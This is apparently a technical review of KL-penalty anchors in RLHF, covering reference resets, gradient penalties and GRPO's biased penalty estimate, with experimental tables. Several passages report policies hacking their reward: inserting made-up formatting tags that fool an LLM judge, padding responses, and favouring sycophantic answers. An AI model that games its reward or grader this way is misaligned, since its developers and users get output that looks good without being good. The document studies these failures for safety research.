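Here a is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the single most achievable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, whose probabilities of "yes" are the safety threshold and a value slightly above the lower baseline. Dividing by a reflects the need for backup plans. If any particular safe outcome is achievable only one time in a billion, the proxy has to identify about a billion safe outcomes.

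If the threshold is 0.5, the baseline value is 0.01 and a is one in a billion, D is 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so the developer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons. If a were one in a million, the minimum would be 2.3 million comparisons, which isn't much more than the largest open data sets contain. Nobody has an estimate of a, so the theorem doesn't settle whether feedback could ever be sufficient.

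Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be prohibitive, partly because describing one outcome of a coding agent's work could take terabytes. But in their analysis, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are rather than on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a trillion were safe, 40 bits would be enough to pick one out.

The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so learning about one gives no information about the rest, whereas real reward models generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with identical values, and argue that grouping doesn't help if the outcomes in a group are all achievable in the same circumstances. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. The theorem also assumes an agent that optimizes perfectly, but a language model stops learning after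 a limited number of training steps.

They also prove that an anchor can help. However little information the designer provides, some combination of proxy reward and KL penalty strength beats the upper baseline. This may not justify a strong pull toward a pretrained model when feedback is limited, because their anchor is a random choice among the best *uninformed* policies. Those policies are safe because they are incompetent, whereas a pretrained model contains a great deal of information about the world, including how to do harm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that staying near a pretrained model is safe. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and the developer's proxy may be a different one.

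### Repairing the reward instead

If the anchor is an imperfect guard, it may be better to correct the reward and let the policy move away from the pretrained model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that pessimistic methods and hard limits on the policy can suppress useful improvement. It cites earlier work arguing that KL penalties can also rule out excellent policies simply for being far from the reference model.

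The example with X and B supports this criticism. Suppose that better instructions halve the raters' bias, so that they reward X + ½B. The best β falls from 0.5 to 0.125, the best K rises from 4 to 40 nats, and the gain in gold reward rises from 1 to 4. No number of extra labels from the original raters could achieve that. A developer who kept β at 0.5 after improving the instructions would gain only 1.75.

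Uncertainty estimates are less useful against this kind of error. One common method trains several reward models and treats their scores as unreliable where they differ. Those differences reveal sampling noise, but with unlimited labels from the same raters, every model learns X + B, so they all give the same scores to responses that are far too agreeable.

Labels on the policy's own responses help with poor coverage, but if the same raters judge these responses, they will still prefer the agreeable ones. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses such responses to keep correcting the reward model during training, which can fix errors in how the reward model generalizes. The method also keeps a KL term, so it supplements the anchor rather than replacing it. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest updating the reward as people watch the agent act, but leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

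Audits address the raters' errors directly. Suppose that experts can measure gold reward accurately but are too expensive to label a whole training set. They score 100 responses from the policy at β = 0.5 and 100 from the policy at β = 0.25. The true averages differ by 1, and the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.27, so these 200 careful judgments would almost certainly show that the weaker pull is worse, whereas ordinary raters would favour it even after a million comparisons. OpenAI took this approach after the sycophancy episode. It planned to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

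An audit can only find faults that the experts recognize, and people may miss the ones that training has made hard to see. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators made more mistakes on programs written by the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. An audit also doesn't limit the policy unless someone acts on the result by raising β, stopping training earlier or changing the reward. In the example, the anchor becomes unnecessary only when the raters' bias is zero, and until then the developer needs the audit to judge how strong the pull should be.

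## What has happened when developers loosened, moved or removed the anchor?

Human feedback usually arrives in batches. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had people compare responses from the latest policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies about once a week. Meta also collected preferences for Llama 2 (2023) in weekly batches, and recent versions of the model wrote the responses. After every round the developer has more comparisons and usually a better policy, and must decide which model the next round should stay close to.

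### What several rounds add up to

Suppose that the developer resets the reference model after every round, so each new policy stays close to the previous one. Write p for the original reference model and r₁, r₂ and so on for the reward models of successive rounds. If each round reaches its optimum, the first policy is p(y) exp(r₁(y)/β), rescaled. The second round multiplies that by exp(r₂(y)/β), and after k rounds the policy is proportional to

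p(y) × exp( [ r₁(y) + r₂(y) + … + r_k(y) ] / β )

If every round uses the same reward model r, the rewards sum to k · r(y), so k rounds at β end at the same policy as one round at β/k. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This is why four rounds at β = 2 matched one round at β = 0.5 in the first section's three-response example.

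With a new reward model in each round, the exponents add up, just as the log-likelihoods of separate batches of data do in Bayesian updating. The Bayesian reading of the penalty did not support the 1/M rule earlier, because M comparisons supplied only one factor of evidence. Resets supply one factor per round. If every round uses a reward model fitted only to m new comparisons, then k = M/m, and the pull toward the original model has weakened to

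β/k = βm/M

A developer can therefore follow the 1/M rule without ever changing β, perhaps without noticing.

Pooling old and new comparisons, as Anthropic did, gives earlier batches more weight if the developer also resets the anchor to the latest policy each round. Suppose each round's reward model averages all the batches so far. After four rounds, the first batch has influenced four reward models and the last batch only one. In the sum of those reward models, the batches have weights of 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, so the first batch, which came from the weakest policy, counts about eight times as much as the last. If the developer instead returns to the original reference model every round, all four batches have equal weight, but the pull at a given β doesn't weaken.

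Resets also accumulate mistakes. Independent noise in the reward models partly cancels in the sum, but a systematic error shared by every batch grows in proportion to k. In the earlier example of raters who like agreeable answers too much, the best β was 0.5, and at 0.25 there was no gain left. If a cautious developer sets β = 2 and resets after every round, the policy is at its best after four rounds and no better than the original model after eight, and every later round makes it worse. As in the three-response example, the training logs would record only a small divergence in each round, here 0.25 nats.

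### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resetting the anchor does more than lower β, the effect described by the β/k result. They used the same Reddit summaries as earlier studies. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward, served as the gold judge and labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries. The team trained a proxy reward model on those labels and optimized policies against it with a version of GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. The first anchor was a supervised fine-tuned model. In the reset runs, they replaced the anchor with the current policy every 200 training steps.

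The table shows how often the gold judge preferred a policy's summary to the data set's reference summary. Trust-region DPO is DPO that periodically resets the reference model.

| | Supervised fine-tuned model | DPO | Trust-region DPO | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
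| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and nothing for the largest Qwen model. With resets, the smaller Pythia model slightly outscored the larger one, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

Too strong a penalty does not fully explain why the fixed-anchor runs did worse. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried values of β from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed anchor and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, and none of the fixed-anchor runs matched the resets. They also kept the original anchor but used β/i in the i-th stage of training, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule clearly beat a constant β but fell short of the resets.

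According to the β/k formula, five rounds at β = 0.3, with resets between them, should be equivalent to one round at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, runs with these two settings had roughly similar proxy rewards, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The policies must therefore have differed in ways that the proxy reward didn't capture. The formula applies only to the optimum, which real runs seldom reach.

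### Flat and sharp optima

Ackermann and colleagues explain the difference by how steeply the proxy reward changes with the policy's weights. At a sharp optimum, a small change in the weights makes the reward drop steeply, while at a flat one it barely changes the reward. If similar responses have similar true quality, a proxy that gives two similar responses very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a sharp optimum is therefore more likely to produce responses that the proxy scores wrongly.

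They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. If two responses are so similar that people would prefer one to the other at most 55% of the time, but the proxy predicts a preference of at least 88%, the pair adds at least 2 × (0.88 − 0.55)², or about 0.22, to the loss used for fitting reward models, compared with the loss under the true rewards. If one pair in ten is like this, the average loss is at least 0.02 higher.

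To check the idea, they measured sharpness by perturbing the policy's weights in 32 random directions and recording the largest drop in proxy reward. They measured the proxy's accuracy by having the gold judge label the policy's own samples. Early in each round, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient (the direction and size of the next weight update) was large. After the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the proxy's error all shrank. The next round then started in a region where the proxy was more accurate, and the new anchor kept the policy near it. Lowering β under the old anchor lets the policy move as freely but doesn't keep it in that region.

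This explanation implies that rounds should continue after the reward has stopped rising. Longer rounds did give more gold reward for the same divergence, although Ackermann and colleagues found that rounds of 400 steps took too much compute. They speculate that the explanation may also account for why trust-region DPO gained so little, since DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

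The theory assumes a policy that picks points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise, which is very different from how a language model writes. Flatness also doesn't protect against a smooth error. In the earlier example, the agreeable raters' reward, X + B, is a straight line with no sharp peaks, yet optimizing it far enough ruins the policy. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour optima that are flat but wrong. Their summarization experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the gold judge supplied the training labels, so they had no systematic error.

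If flatness is what matters, a developer could aim for it directly. Ackermann and colleagues subtract from the objective a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient. To estimate the penalty's effect, they compute the gradient, move the weights slightly in that direction, compute the gradient again and compare the two. The penalty doesn't depend on any earlier model, so it doesn't pull the weights toward the pretrained one.

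They compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying both the preferences and the final judgments:

| | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed anchor | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets no longer had an advantage on this task. The gradient penalty did best at every size, and using no penalty did worst. An anchor therefore helped when the reward came from learned preferences, but the gradient penalty, which isn't an anchor, helped more.

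### A penalty that fades by accident

Some of the advantage of resets on the summaries may come from the way software computes the KL penalty. The correct update pulls back on a response in proportion to log(q/p), where q is its probability under the policy and p its probability under the reference model. Liu and colleagues show that the version popularized by GRPO uses 1 − p/q instead. The two agree when q and p are close but not otherwise:

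| Policy's probability relative to the reference model's | Correct pull | GRPO's pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| One hundredth | −4.6 | −99 |

GRPO's pull on a response never exceeds 1, however overused the response becomes. Its penalty therefore weakens relative to the correct penalty as the policy drifts, even if no one lowers β.

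In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of the penalty by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Adding the log-ratio to the reward gives a correct gradient on average, and it produced better models on mathematics and other tasks. GRPO's version gave a biased gradient but was stable. Two other versions caused instability or a complete collapse. One of these puts the plain log-ratio in the training loss, which exerts no pull on average, so a developer who used it would have no working anchor at any value of β.

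Ackermann and colleagues put their penalty in the loss, using the standard estimate from TRL, one of the public libraries where Shah and colleagues say these problems have spread. The usual approximation is accurate when q/p is close to 1. Frequent resets keep it there, whereas a fixed anchor lets the ratio grow. So a correctly computed penalty toward a fixed anchor might have done better than the summarization table suggests, and two recipes with the same published β may exert quite different pulls.

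### Why a moving anchor can help even with a perfect reward

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for resets other than errors in the reward. Even with the exact rewards it uses, ordinary training can make the best response rarer while the average reward is rising.

For example, suppose a model gives the best response, worth 1, 10% of the time, a good response, worth 0.9, 80% of the time, and a worthless one 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.82. A basic training step changes each response's score inside the model by the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The good response's score rises by 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, while the best response's score rises by only 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the best response's probability has fallen from 10%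 to 9.7%, although the average reward has risen to 0.83.

If this continues, the best response can become so rare that training almost never samples it and has little to learn from. Huang and colleagues prove that recovery can take exponentially many steps, even when the original model gave a best response at least one time in six. A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent this, because its weight, β, has to be small for the policy to get close to the highest reward. With a small β, the penalty pulls the policy back strongly only after the best response has nearly vanished.

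Resets allow a large β in each round. The policy then takes a short and well-behaved step, and the steps add up. If every round reaches its optimum, the distance from the highest possible reward after k rounds is at most

β log C / k

where C is the coverage coefficient from learning theory for a policy that always gives a best response. With β = 0.5 and C = 10, the limit is 1.15 after one round and 0.115 after ten. The rounds don't have to be perfect, but the errors in them have to be small. Huang and colleagues contrast this with the common habit of taking one to four updates per batch, often with no penalty or with one chosen as if the anchor were fixed. Their full guarantees cover a simplified policy with fixed features, and they treat each response as a single choice.

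Maximizing the reward faster helps only if the reward is right. With a flawed reward model, the same mathematics implies faster over-optimization. The theory therefore supports resets much more strongly when the reward comes from a unit test than when it comes from a model of human preferences.

### Moving the anchor only part of the way

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep some of the original anchor. They point out that PPO's limit on each update comes into conflict with the KL penalty, because fewer and fewer policies are close to both a recent policy and the initial model as training goes on. Their solution is to penalize divergence from each, with weight α on the initial model and 1 − α on the current policy. This is the same as using a single reference model proportional to

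(initial model)^α × (current policy)^(1 − α)

An α of 1 gives the usual fixed anchor, and an α of 0 gives a reset at every step.

The value of α determines whether the drift stops. If the reward stays the same and each step reaches its optimum, every step keeps a fraction 1 − α of the tilt so far and adds another 1/β. For any α above zero, the total approaches 1/(αβ), so the pull weakens only to the level of a single round with a coefficient of αβ. With the agreeable raters, β = 2 and α = 0.25 would bring the policy to the best β, 0.5, and hold it there, whereas full resets would carry it past that point. The developer would still need to know that 0.5 was the best value.

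In the experiments, adding the second penalty to PPO raised the win rate over the initial model from 80.9% to 88.4% on a set of requests for help, as judged by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. He and colleagues then built a simpler algorithm on the same idea and varied α. Smaller values improved performance and lengthened the responses. At α = 0, the policy began to exploit the reward by writing needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked the marker that ends a response. Keeping a tenth of the original anchor (α = 0.1) worked well.

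Full resets succeeded on the Reddit summaries, which seems to conflict with this, but the timing was very different. Ackermann and colleagues held each anchor still for 200 steps, long enough for the policy to settle. An α of 0 moves the anchor with the policy at every step, so the anchor can slow the policy down but never pull it back.

### What sets the schedule

These methods use the reward or the number of training steps, not the number of comparisons, to decide when to move the anchor. ProRL, a recipe for long training runs on verifiable rewards, resets the anchor when the reward stops improving. According to Ackermann and colleagues, its developers worried that the KL term would eventually outweigh the reward. Trust-region DPO resets the anchor after a set number of updates, to counter DPO's tendency to make preferred responses less likely along with rejected ones. *ARMOR* (2026), a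 method for stabilizing reinforcement learning, tried resets after 80, 120 and 160 steps, and all three led to a higher peak than never resetting.

The quality of the new anchor also mattered. *ARMOR* reached much higher performance when it started from a checkpoint saved at the peak of an earlier run than from one saved after performance had dropped. Resetting the anchor on a fixed schedule could therefore preserve a bad policy, so developers would do better to test a policy before making it the anchor.

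In the summarization experiments, the number of labels stayed at 278,496 throughout. The pull toward the original model still weakened, and the policy improved for three of the four models. This shows that a developer can get more from the same feedback by moving the anchor, though the experiments didn't test whether more feedback would justify moving it further or sooner.

### Recipes with no KL penalty

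Many recent training recipes omit the penalty, mostly when training on verifiable rewards. Ackermann and colleagues give GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples, and say the aim was to let the policy move further from its starting point. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". He also shows logs from training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model without the penalty (β = 0). Over about a million training episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy.

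TMax, a recipe from Lambert's team for agents that work in a computer terminal, is more informative because the team measured the penalty's effect. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe drops the penalty (β = 0). The amount of feedback played no part in that decision.

Descriptions of the Kimi models disagree. Lambert says that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi K2 among the models that kept the penalty. The analysis by Huang and colleagues suggests how both descriptions could arise. The K2 objective has no separate KL term, but it trains the policy to make

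β × log(policy / the policy that wrote the batch)

match each response's reward minus the average reward. The policy that wrote the batch acts as an anchor, and it changes with every batch. By this account, K2 dropped the pull toward its starting model but kept a pull toward its own recent past. Huang and colleagues also count DeepSeek's published procedures among those that keep an explicit penalty and periodically reset the reference model.

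Lambert describes a general shift in this direction for agents that use tools. Their tasks can run to more than 20 turns, and by the time a task ends, the policy being trained has changed from the version that began it. The programs that generate responses and those that train on them also compute slightly different probabilities. In TMax, instability grew in tasks of more than ten turns and was absent in those of fewer than five. Newer methods therefore ignore parts of a response where the two versions' probabilities differ too much. This limits the size of each update but not how far the policy can move from the pretrained model over thousands of updates.

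The older penalty may still be useful, because Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stabilize training when the responses come from an outdated version of the policy.

### The same task with two kinds of reward

The recipes alone don't show why dropping the penalty works, because verifiable rewards differ from human feedback in two ways. A program that checks answers never runs out of labels, and it makes few mistakes. When training goes well without the anchor, either difference could be the reason.

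Ackermann and colleagues separated the two by training Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with two different rewards. In one version, a program checked the policy's final answer against the correct one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored correctness from 1 to 5, given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's reasoning. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

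| | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all of its ability without the penalty but improved by 18 points with it. The policies trained without the penalty had learned to add brackets and made-up formatting tags that disrupted the judge's scoring.

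The judge could supply as many labels as the program could, and it scored the policy's own responses throughout training, which is the kind of coverage that learning theorists recommend. The policy still needed a penalty because the judge made mistakes that the policy could learn to cause. So unlimited labels with good coverage aren't enough to make the anchor unnecessary. In this experiment, the need for it depended on how reliable the labels were.

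The experiment used small models and one easy data set, and the judge was no larger than the bigger policy. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for this experiment, so a value below 0.05 might have hurt the smaller model less. The collapse to 1.9% is too large for these details to explain, but the size of the penalty's benefit could be quite different in other settings.

Better judges reduced the problem. Ackermann and colleagues also trained the smaller policy with judges of 3 and 4 billion parameters. The policy trained with the gradient penalty and the weakest judge was about as accurate as the one trained with a stronger judge and no penalty. A developer can therefore get some of the penalty's protection by improving the source of the labels.

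Training against a program that checks answers can still cause milder distortions. On a harder set of mathematics problems, an unpenalized 1.5-billion-parameter model improved for the first 250 steps. Over the next 750, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. On GSM8K, the unpenalized policy optimized the formatting reward at the expense of correct answers. These losses are small compared with the damage from training against the judge, which fits Lambert's view that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization.

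### What this implies for human feedback

People's preferences are closer to the judge than to the program, because raters can be persuaded, hurried or flattered, and a policy trained on their choices can learn which features win approval. Removing the penalty from mathematics and coding recipes showed that reinforcement learning can stay stable without a pull toward the starting model, and that the pull can reduce performance when the reward is accurate. It gives almost no evidence about how well the anchor guards against a flawed reward, because the rewards in those recipes have few flaws to exploit.

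The AlpacaFarm experiments are more relevant, although an AI model stood in for the raters. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 86,016 comparisons for each reward model. The resulting reward models differed in accuracy, and so did the final win rates:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed anchor | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
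| KL penalty, reference resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

Resets beat the fixed anchor only in the third run, which seems to have had the most accurate reward model. There were only three runs, and their starting policies also differed. But the number of comparisons, M, was the same in all three, so a rule based on M would have led all three developers to the same choice. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses would have given a developer some reason to let the anchor move in the third run and to keep it fixed in the first.
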